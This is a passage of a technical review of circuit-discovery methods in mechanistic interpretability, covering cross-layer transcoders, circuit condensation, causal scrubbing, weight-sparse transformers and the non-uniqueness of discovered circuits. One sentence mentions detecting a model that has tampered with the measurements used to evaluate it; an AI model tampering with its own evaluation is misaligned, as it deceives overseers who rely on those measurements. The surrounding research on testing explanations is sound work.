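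The replication by Wu and colleagues also suggests that the signal is spread over more heads than the usual account implies. A trained direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70%. No single head in that layer got above 0%, and the two heads that Wang and colleagues held responsible together reached less than 20%. This accuracy counts only swaps that change the final answer, so heads that scored 0% may still contribute partially.

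### Transcoders that skip a step

A diagram can also show too few steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from 2026, examined the kind of transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues use for attribution graphs. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

from four true-or-false inputs. The first layer works out the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features never became active. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. A graph drawn from this transcoder would show a single step from input to answer, although cutting the connection between the network's two layers destroys the answer.

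The training objective encourages this shortcut because it penalizes active features, and a feature that is already active in an early layer can write to later layers with almost no added penalty. Separate transcoders for each layer can't write to later layers, and in the same test they kept the second step.

The evidence from real language models is preliminary, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained for single layers showed no such imbalance. The two kinds also sometimes gave very different explanations of the same behavior. Single-layer transcoders can also depart from the mechanism they replace, as an earlier example in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal, shows using a network that computes the absolute value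 of a number.

### What a condensed circuit explains

To get circuits small enough to test exhaustively, Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, combined pruning with retraining. The method adds an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to a model whose own weights stay frozen. It then repeats four steps:

1. Score the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Cut the lowest-scoring 30%, replacing their activations with corrupted ones.
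3. Train the adapter until the output through the remaining edges resembles the original model's.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task falls by at most 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by at most 5%. Otherwise undo it and try a cut half as large.

The condensed circuits had fewer edges than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models in 30 of 32 combinations of four behaviors and eight language models. On average, they were 8.1 times smaller. Running the same loop without training the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, so most of the reduction comes from changing the model rather than from a better search.

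The small circuits allow some checks that were impractical before. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, few enough to test them all. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of 19 circuits and found that 11 contained no smaller circuit that still worked.

On the John and Mary task, the condensed circuit in GPT-2 Small had 24 heads, 17 of which had a role in Wang and colleagues' account. Senthil Kumar tested that account with interchange interventions on the signal from the S-inhibition heads. The answer changed as predicted in 93.0% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in a comparable circuit from the unmodified model, and 64.5% in the full unmodified model. The figure for a random set of the same size was 3%.

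The explanation therefore fits the condensed circuit better than it fits the model it was written for. Even ordinary pruning, with no retraining, raised the score by 9 percentage points. Pruning probably removes other routes by which the full model gets the same information, and these routes would weaken the effect of a swap. A researcher who runs the test only on the circuit will overestimate how well the explanation describes the full model.

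Senthil Kumar gives several reasons to think the condensed circuits stay close to the original models. The circuits chose the same answer as the original models on a median of 96.5% of test examples. They also predicted the original models' mistakes better than ordinary circuits of the same size did in 10 of the 11 cases where the comparison was possible. In each model, EAP-IG had already ranked most of the kept edges highly before any training.

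These results do not show that the edges carry the same information as in the original model. The adapter was trained to match outputs, not intermediate steps, so an edge can stay in the graph while the information it carries changes. The edge count also leaves out any computation inside the adapter. According to the paper, the circuit describes the adapted model and matches the original closely but not necessarily exactly. The condensed circuit is a good source of hypotheses about the original model, which researchers can then test by swapping activations in the unmodified model.

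### Cost, strictness and vague hypotheses

These tests take far more work than computing a faithfulness score. Causal scrubbing follows each path from the output back to the input separately, so in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the explanation. The number of possible interchange interventions grows with the number of input pairs and the number of sets of variables a researcher could swap.

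Causal scrubbing is also strict about which inputs count as equivalent. If a head tracks the proportion of opening parentheses in a string, the method doesn't allow its activation at 50% to be swapped for its activation at 51%, although the difference may be harmless. Redwood Research acknowledges that it is inconsistent to require exact equality for each swap while accepting hypotheses that recover only part of the performance. Some swaps are also impossible in practice. If a hypothesis treats texts as equivalent only when they have the same name at the same three positions, a dataset may contain no second text to swap in.

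In other ways the method is too lenient. It can overrate an explanation that omits parts working against the behavior, such as the negative heads. It can also give an explanation a better score for ignoring a correlation. Suppose two components always add the same error, either +1 or −1. Their combined error is always +2 or −2, so the average squared error is 4. If their activations are taken from separate inputs, the errors cancel half the time and the average falls to 2. The scrubbed model then does better than the full model because the hypothesis left out the correlation. The team proposes letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis and look for those that change the score most.

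A vague hypothesis is harder to test. The label "handles grammar" doesn't determine which inputs should be equivalent for a head, so no particular swap follows from it. At the extreme, the hypothesis that the output depends on the whole input allows no swaps that matter, and it recovers 100% of the performance while explaining nothing. But researchers have to think of precise hypotheses, and Stanford AI Lab notes that those who test the wrong ones may miss a causal structure that exists.

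The scores are also hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, a member of the Redwood Research team, later wrote that his biggest regret about the work was thinking he knew what the percentages meant. A hypothesis that recovers half of the performance might be mostly right and missing small details, or it might be wrong about the main mechanism. In another comment, he called the method the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but said the team had stopped working on interpretability partly because the scores were low. He now thinks researchers who use a model's internals should judge their methods by their performance on a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to evaluate it.

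## What did close checks of weight-sparse transformers find?

Testing a mechanism is laborious partly because each component of an ordinary language model connects to so many others. In November 2025, Leo Gao and five colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models with far fewer connections, pruned them, and drew some of the resulting circuits almost completely. In February 2026, Jacob Drori repeated the main experiment on other tasks. He also found small, readable circuits, but several of them worked differently from the models they came from.

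### A model with one weight in a thousand

The OpenAI models are transformers, most of them with eight layers, trained on Python code. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team says another advantage is that such a model has no interference weights. The drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary dense models of similar ability, in which nearly all weights are nonzero.

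Each node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight.

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that turned each node fully on or off, minimizing the task error plus a penalty for size. Training used approximate gradients, much like DiscoGP's straight-through estimator. Nodes that were off took their average activation over the model's general training data.

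The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right token (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86). This loss rewards right answers rather than agreement with the full model. Tuning the pruning settings separately for each model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time, helped the circuits reach the target. So did fitting a scale and a shift to each circuit's final logits, which the team did because the circuits' probabilities were often badly calibrated. They acknowledge that it's unclear whether this fitting is justified in general.

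Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Performance on the tasks collapsed in the necessity test, so the models depend on the nodes in these circuits.

### Closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on three kinds of channel in an attention head. The current position sends out a query, every position so far offers a key, and the head copies values mainly from the positions whose keys best match the query. The circuit works as follows:

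1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. Its query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the type of mark to the last position, where a positive value favors a double mark and a negative value a single one.

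The researchers tested whether the query is constant by fixing it at one value throughout the general training data. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good approximation.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Through the other 32, the same parts could have additional functions elsewhere. One of the head's output nodes kept its meaning across the general training data. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero outside strings. But the team says it picked this node as an especially clean example.

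The OpenAI team interpreted three circuits in detail, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about a day on each. They removed leftover nodes by hand and checked their descriptions of the remaining nodes by patching activations. The least tidy circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

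### Predicting the model's mistakes

The third circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Three channels detect opening brackets. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to every token, so it averages the detectors' signal over the text. A head in layer 4 then favors two closing brackets if that average exceeds a threshold.

The circuit can close the wrong number of brackets because it uses the average number of opening brackets per token instead of a count. Suppose it writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15 and one otherwise. It correctly writes two for a nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens (an average of 0.2) and one for a flat list with 1 in 10 (0.1). But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, the average falls to 0.1 and the circuit wrongly writes only one. If a comment before the flat list contains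 a stray opening bracket, making 2 in 12 tokens, the average rises to 0.17 and the circuit wrongly writes two.

The researchers tried both kinds of prompt on the full model, and it made both mistakes. On long lists, its errors varied with the activation of the channel that carries the average. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

These predictions are stronger evidence than the drawing. Pruning selects nodes that do well on the task's prompts, so good performance on them is partly due to the selection. The new prompts came from outside that set, and the researchers tested them on the full, unpruned model. The predictions also specified the direction of each error. A model that matched every opening bracket with a closing one would have handled both kinds of prompt correctly.

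These results are stronger evidence for the averaging than for this exact set of nodes. Dense models make the same mistake on long lists, so other arrangements of components can produce it. The link with the channel's activation narrows the possibilities, but it is a correlation.

The drawing of this circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is also simpler than what the model contains. It omits 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which the researchers removed as redundant, rescaling two activations to compensate. To justify one removal, they replaced layer 3's contribution to the average with a linear function of layer 2's. This raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token on general training data, compared with 0.004 for setting the contribution to zero. They warn that rescaling freely can hide real computation.

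The team also tested whether findings from a sparse model carry over to a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one into those of the other. In one experiment, the prompt contained a double quotation mark. The team changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark and translated the change into the dense model, whose probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on predicting a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers call this work preliminary.

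### What mean ablation leaves untested

The circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, according to an appendix to the paper. In the team's early experiments, it was much harder to find circuits that still worked when the nodes outside them took random values from real data than when those nodes were mean-ablated.

The researchers also tested whether values with the same meaning were interchangeable, by restricting each node to two values. The circuits still worked on many tasks, but not all. In the bracket task, for example, one node has three meaningful levels, which distinguish text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list.

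The team still considers mean ablation adequate. They argue that the unnatural states it can create should harm performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation would tend to make circuits look worse than they are.

This argument works for a circuit that a researcher chose in advance, but it is weaker for one found by a search, because the search keeps whatever combination of ablations scores well. Even if very few combinations score well by accident, training a mask can easily find them.

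### Drori's replication

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for accidents of this kind. He worked in the Anthropic Fellows Program and trained two-layer models on SimpleStories, a collection of stories in plain English. Three of the models were sparse, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero, and one was dense. He used three tasks:

- Pronouns: continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is female.
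- Simplified IOI: continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", matching the first name.
- Question marks: decide whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a period.

The result about size mostly held up. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The models had different numbers of nonzero weights, from 0.5 to 1.4 million, so this comparison is less controlled than OpenAI's.

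Drori followed OpenAI's pruning method closely but used zero ablation, because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. A commenter on his post said they had generally found the opposite in their own experiments. Drori later wrote that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes instead of about 10.

He also built an interactive viewer that shows a node's activations in either the pruned or the full model. A reader who saw only the pruned model's activations could give a node a sensible label without noticing that it behaves differently in the full model.

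### Readable circuits that work differently

Drori first tested a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. For example, "when rita went to the woods," had to continue with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or roughly 95% probability for the correct word. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

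The threefold difference in size is some evidence that the real task is easier to find in the model. But without the nonsense task for comparison, 30 nodes would have looked like a very small circuit. The model does represent whether a name is male or female, and pruning apparently connected that information to arbitrary words. A loss based only on the required word can't expose this problem, but comparing the circuit's predictions with the full model's would have done so immediately, since a model wouldn't learn this rule from ordinary English.

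The circuit for the ordinary pronoun task had a subtler fault. It gives the right pronoun but lacks the step in which the full model finds the name. The circuit uses one attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed all of the head's query and key nodes, so in the circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the head's remaining value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive on other words, so averaging over the whole prompt passes on little except the name.

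In other circuits, a node's activations changed after pruning:

| Task and layer | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified IOI, first layer | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Simplified IOI, second layer | At the last token, the sign depends on the gender of the first name | At the last token, the activation doesn't depend on the first name |
| Question marks, second layer | Negative on questions, about zero otherwise | At the end of a sentence, the activation doesn't separate questions from statements |

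The first change may be fairly mild, since the node separates male from female names in both networks. The other two directly contradict the claim about the mechanism. In the circuit, these nodes carry the information that determines the answer, but in the full model they don't carry it at the position where it is needed.

Drori's last test used new prompts. For simplified IOI, he pruned only on prompts whose two names had opposite genders. A model can get the right pronoun on all of these by either matching the first name's gender or choosing the opposite of the second name's. The opposite-of-second rule always fails when both names have the same gender. The second-largest model, with 1 in 200 weights nonzero, was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it can't rely on the opposite-of-second rule alone.

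He ran the pruning 100 times on this model, with different starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun on same-gender prompts, so they had captured only the second rule.

Drori concludes that the full model must use the first rule. The model could also use the second rule a little, since its accuracy is lower when the two rules conflict. In that case, pruning would have isolated a real but minor influence that could be mistaken for the whole mechanism. Either way, the circuits wrongly predict how the full model behaves on a small variation of the task.

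### How normalization amplifies a small circuit

Layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, is part of the reason so few nodes can reach a low loss. Rushing and Nanda linked it to self-repair. Pruning removes most of the model at once, so the effect of normalization can be much larger.

Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the signal for the right word, and normalization divides the total by S = 10, giving 1. A circuit that keeps only two of the nodes has a signal of 2. If the stream shrinks so that S = 2, the normalized signal is still 2/2 = 1, so the circuit gives the same answer as the full model while using a fifth of the nodes.

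Drori's first sign of this was that the residual stream after the last layer was smaller in the pruned model than in the full one. He then froze the normalization by recording the values of S in the full model for each batch of prompts and using them in the circuit. In the example above, the two-node circuit would then produce 2/10 = 0.2, and pruning would have to keep more nodes. With the normalization frozen, circuits were much larger at the same loss.

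Freezing had mixed effects on the same-gender prompts. In the model with 1 in 200 weights nonzero, circuits did better with freezing than without. In the smaller model, with 1 in 64 weights nonzero, they did worse, which surprised Drori. He had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference. He still thinks freezing is right in principle, because it blocks one way of reaching a low loss, but it doesn't make a circuit faithful by itself.

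The OpenAI team fitted a scale to their circuits' final logits, which could have a similar effect. Multiplying the two-node circuit's output of 0.2 by five would restore it to 1 even with the normalization frozen. Researchers who want to rule out amplification therefore need to control both the normalization and the scale.

### Ablating only some of the rest

Another commenter on Drori's post, who works on splitting a model's weights into simpler components, described a related problem. If a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, pruning can find a set of ablations whose harmful effects cancel out. The commenter suggested ablating only part of what lies outside the circuit, selected either at random or by an adversarial search for the most damaging subset.

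Suppose a network has three nodes: K adds 3 to the output, P adds 4, and Q subtracts 4. The full model outputs 3, and it still outputs 3 when P and Q are both set to zero. K would therefore pass the standard test as the circuit, and P and Q would count as irrelevant. But ablating only P gives 3 − 4 = −1, and ablating only Q gives 3 + 4 = 7. If P and Q each have an even chance of ablation, the test exposes the problem half the time. An adversary trying to lower the output would ablate only P.

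The adversary is another trained mask. It uses gradients to choose which of the nodes outside the circuit to ablate, making the loss as high as possible. Some of these nodes can keep running, so pruning can't rely on the residual stream shrinking, and the commenter argues that this makes freezing the normalization unnecessary. The commenter's group makes the adversary use one choice of nodes for a whole batch, because if it could choose different nodes for every input, it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit.

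This is a stricter test of the behavior claim, but it doesn't replace the necessity test. In the toy network with two detectors, the circuit made of A and D outputs 5 on clean inputs whether or not the adversary ablates B and C, so it passes even though the full model can work without A. The commenter's group developed the method for a different purpose, so its value for weight-sparse circuits still has to be tested.

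### How far the two studies conflict

Drori did not test the string-closing or bracket-counting circuits. His models had fewer layers and were trained on stories instead of code, and he used zero ablation instead of mean ablation. The evidence for the bracket circuit includes predictions that were confirmed in the full model, and his results give no reason to doubt those. They also cast little doubt on the string circuit, whose parts the OpenAI researchers checked by patching.

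These findings matter more for the 17 tasks that were not studied as closely. The evidence for those circuits is their small size, their low loss and the necessity test. The nonsense circuit was also small and had a low loss, but it would fail the necessity test because the full model has no such behavior to lose. The test therefore adds evidence beyond size and loss. However, a node can be necessary in the full model and still do a different job in the circuit, as the changed activations suggest.

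Drori also ran a check that comes closer to testing completeness. He measured how much the loss rose when he ablated each node separately, then counted how many of the most important nodes, such as the top 20, were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined scored poorly. He doesn't consider this decisive because many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning. They may only supply a constant background that keeps the other activations in their normal range.

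The 16-fold difference in size is harder to judge. OpenAI used the same pruning method on sparse and dense models, so the method's faults affect the results for both, though not necessarily equally. Drori proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. He thinks his results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising.

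There have been few public replies to Drori's findings. One commenter called the evidence of changed activations and attention patterns "very crisp". The abstract for the 2026 conference presentation of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still describes the validation as having "considerable rigor" and doesn't mention the findings.

### Labels for single weights

One way to study sparse training separately from pruning is to examine a weight without extracting a circuit at all. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for OpenAI's sparse model, Drori's sparse and dense models, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. They tested a sample of nonzero weights from the MLP blocks:

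1. Set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these places to a language model and ask for short Python functions that describe when the weight matters. The researchers used 100 candidates for each weight.
3. Test each function by leaving the weight on only where the function is true, then only where it is false.

A good description should recover most of the lost performance in the first case and little in the second. If R₁ and R₀ are the shares recovered in the two cases, the score is

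score = min(R₁, 1 − R₀)

A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half the positions in the text. For example, a function that recovers 90% where it is true and 20% where it is false scores 0.8. A function that picks positions at random scores at most about 0.5.

One weight in OpenAI's model was described by the condition that the current token is "import" or "from". Leaving the weight on only at those tokens recovered all of the lost performance, while leaving it on only at other tokens recovered none.

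The share of weights that passed depended strongly on the test:

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Consistently across ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 conference abstract that appears to describe the same work, reports only the rates for new text, which are 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. All four rates are lower on the strictest test, but the relative advantage of sparse models is much larger. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

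Some of the sparse models' advantage comes from having many more weights whose removal noticeably changed the loss, since these were the easiest to describe. Even among these weights, only about a quarter passed the strictest test. The descriptions could use only nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to a broader idea, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, would count as uninterpretable.

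These results support Drori's distinction between training and pruning. His sparse model did much better than his dense model in a test that changes one weight and leaves the rest of the network in place. Because only one weight changes, a search can't assemble a misleading combination of ablations. The test can still miss a weight's role, because removing one weight may have no effect if another does the same job.

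Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that a label describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. One example is a weight in OpenAI's string-closing circuit that stops the model from predicting a closing quotation mark too early. Functions that used only the current token scored −0.98 at best, since the same mark can open or close a string. The best score rose to 0.83 when the functions could also use up to eight earlier tokens.

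## Would another run or another dataset yield the same circuit?

Drori's 100 pruning runs on one model produced circuits that followed different rules, and other researchers also get different circuits when they repeat a search. One possible reason is chance, because the search may start from random values or use only a sample of the possible prompts. Another is that the researcher may have changed the inputs, for instance by rewording the prompts. A third is that several circuits may reproduce the behavior equally well, and the search returns only one of them. Repeated runs and more data reduce the effect of chance, but they don't give a reason to choose between circuits that work equally well.

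### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), which some papers call Jaccard similarity. For two circuits with edge sets E₁ and E₂,

IoU = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

The intersection over union (IoU) of two circuits' edges is 1 if the circuits are identical and 0 if they share no edges. The same formula works for nodes. If two circuits of equal size share half their edges, the IoU is only 1/3, because the union is larger than either circuit.

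In the toy network, a circuit containing only A reproduces the full model's outputs when every other component takes its corrupted value, and so does a circuit containing only B. Both score 100%, but they share no components, so their IoU is 0. Adding the constant component D to both raises the IoU to 1/3 without changing what either circuit does, so shared components that have no effect can make two circuits look more alike.

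An IoU should also be compared with the value expected for random circuits. Two random circuits that each keep a fraction p of the edges share about p² of all edges and together cover 2p − p², so their expected IoU is p/(2 − p). This is 1.5% when each keeps 3% of the edges, but 18% when each keeps 31%.

### When the seed or the sample changes

Importance scores are averages over prompts, so edges near the cutoff can swap ranks when the prompts change. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 0.11 and 0.10, and each score varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge ranks higher about 24% of the time.

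In *Mechanistic interpretability as statistical estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat a circuit found by EAP-IG as an estimate with its own variance. According to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), Méloux and colleagues found that the circuits can vary substantially between runs on the same dataset, and change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

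Two other papers measured the overlap directly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* varied the random seed in methods that train a mask on GPT-2 Small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC on new samples of prompts for a copying task. The last column of the table gives the chance formula's result for the average circuit size.

| What changed | Search | IoU | IoU by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | DiscoGP, John and Mary task | 18.5% | 1.5% |
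| Seed | Edge Pruning trained on right answers, same task | 6.4% (lowest pair) | 0.4% |
| Seed | Edge Pruning trained to match the full model, same task | 34.0% (lowest pair) | 0.8% |
| Sample of prompts | ACDC, copying task, largest model | 38.5% (average) | 1.4% |

All four figures are far above chance, so the model and the task constrain the search, but not enough to determine one circuit. The lowest overlap rose from 6.4% to 34.0% when Edge Pruning was trained to match the full model's predictions for every word, instead of just to prefer the right name. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* suggests that this stricter target makes the search keep edges that have little to do with the task. But the stricter target also rules out circuits that get the right answer without being faithful to the full model.

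ACDC has no random seed, but it must visit the attention heads in some order. Shuffling the heads within each layer produced circuits that averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. About half of a typical circuit therefore didn't depend on the order, while the rest depended partly on the arbitrary numbering of the heads.

### When the inputs change

The names in the John and Mary task are interchangeable, so a search should give the same circuit for John and Mary as for Alice and Bob. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that EAP gives different circuits when only the names change, and that their overlap falls as more edges are kept.

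*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether a model handles different inputs by different mechanisms, using five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model has to reproduce the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They drew three samples of prompts for each condition and ran ACDC on each sample in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

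The circuits initially seemed to specialize. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, though IoU differed by only 0.013 to 0.032. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger than circuits for common ones.

The researchers then checked whether the edges that appeared in only one condition did anything special for it. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band:

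transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

If edges found only with rare words raise accuracy by 0.50 on rare words and by an average of 0.45 on other inputs, the transfer efficiency is 90%. A value near 100% means the edges help with any input, while a value near 0 would mean they are specialized. The five models scored between 81.4% and 97.0%. Adding the same number of random edges contributed little, so the gains don't come just from having more edges.

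These edges were also unstable, with only 1–2% appearing in all three extractions for their condition. Several useful edges seem to be available to ACDC, and small differences in the prompts affect which ones it keeps.

The circuits shared a core only if it is defined loosely, as the edges found in most of the five conditions. These edges recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. Edges found in all five conditions recovered between 13.7% and 71.4%, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Keeping only the edges common to all runs can therefore discard edges the circuit needs.

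Edges still performed slightly better in their own condition, with accuracy 0.016 to 0.029 higher. This advantage was no longer significant when the researchers used mean ablation, which suggests that it came partly from the corrupted activations. The transfer test could have missed smaller effects.

Two further checks support the paper's claim that the circuits share one mechanism. The researchers swapped internal activations between frequency bands and found them interchangeable. They also trained small transformers in which a cue determines whether the model copies a word from the prompt or recalls a memorized pairing. Ablations confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the same set of tests detected the difference, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms at least when the separation is that clear. The paper doesn't rule out specialization at particular token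 positions or in features inside a component.

### Several circuits that work

Even with unlimited data, more than one circuit may fit. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they trained the networks on Boolean functions and listed every explanation that met the usual criteria. They tried two approaches, finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then locating it in the network. Both gave many valid answers. A network could have several circuits with zero error, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size.

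In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if perfect data would determine its value. The explanations were not identifiable in this sense from the tests the researchers applied. A stricter test might still distinguish them, just as ablating A alone distinguishes the toy network from its variant that needs both detectors.

Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, so *All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for alternatives deliberately. It first finds a circuit R with DiscoGP, restricted to masks over edges. Then it searches again with an added penalty for reusing R's edges:

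L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the full model, l_e is the trained number that controls the switch for edge e, and σ(l_e) represents how likely the edge is to be on.

On the John and Mary task, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both answered every prompt correctly with all other edges set to zero. They shared most of their nodes but only 96 edges, an IoU of 4.1%. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On the paper's other eight benchmarks, the IoU ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%.

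It is less clear that the full model has two independent ways of doing the task. Removing the smaller circuit from the full model leaves 1,193 of the larger circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing. In the toy network, by contrast, B still works when A is removed. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial or the rest of the model interferes with what remains of the larger circuit. DiscoGP also trains its masks so that the model fails without the circuit, so the search method is partly responsible for this result. The paper argues that both circuits are active during normal operation, but running each one with everything else set to zero can't show that.

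The researchers also ran the search 20 times. With the overlap penalty, only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. They take this as evidence against a common core. But the number of edges shared by all circuits can't grow as runs are added, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share none. The 11 shared edges do seem to form a core, since they alone still answered over 90% of the prompts correctly.

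### Three edges that seem essential

The researchers searched those 11 edges for the smallest set that still worked and found three that reached 86.7% accuracy. They run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of one attention head, and from that head to the output. McDougall and colleagues had studied this head for suppressing words that already appear in the text. With no query or key inputs left, the head attends equally to every token, so it would lower the score of the repeated name twice and that of the right name once. This may be why such a small circuit works without any of the name movers that Wang and colleagues described.

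When the researchers prohibited all three edges, DiscoGP could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. The full model kept at least 99.8% accuracy when they removed any one of the edges, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two. The three edges form a single path, so removing one already breaks it. The drop after removing two must therefore involve other routes that use the same edges.

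The three edges were also not essential when the researchers split the task by word order. In one half, the right answer is always the first name mentioned, and in the other it is always the second. DiscoGP found sparse, accurate circuits for each half without the three edges. However, a circuit for one half can succeed by copying the name in a fixed position, without identifying which name is repeated. The result may therefore reflect an easier task rather than another way of doing the original one.

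### A proof that depends on counting

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. It treats a circuit's effect on the logits as a sum of separate contributions from its edges, then divides the possible sums into small bins. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits must fall in the same bin and give nearly the same output. If one bin contains enough circuits, at least two of them must also have little overlap.

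The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, whose proof leaves out normalization and assumes that edges add up almost linearly. The proof shows that two circuits resemble each other, but it is an additional assumption that they match the full model. The counting condition is also hard to meet, because it requires more circuits than bins. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP block, or 156 for GPT-2 Small, so there are at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Each logit on each prompt adds a dimension with at least two bins. A test with 100 prompts and two logits per prompt therefore has at least 2²⁰⁰ bins, so counting alone doesn't force any two circuits to share one.

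### One mechanism or many?

The two papers agree that researchers shouldn't call a single discovered circuit the mechanism for a task, but they interpret the alternative circuits differently. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes low-overlap circuits as competing mechanisms, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that its circuits carry out the same computation with different edges.

Part of the disagreement is about what "mechanism" means. Overlap between circuits doesn't show whether A and B in the toy network are different parts doing the same computation, because they detect the cue in the same way, or compute different things, because A responds to color and B to outline.

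The ACDC circuits came from an ordinary search and shared at least about half their edges in every model, so findings about them may not carry over to circuits found with a penalty on overlap. The low-overlap circuits had to give the right answer with the rest of the model zeroed, which is a lenient test of whether they match the full model. Nobody swapped activations between them to check whether they compute the same intermediate values.

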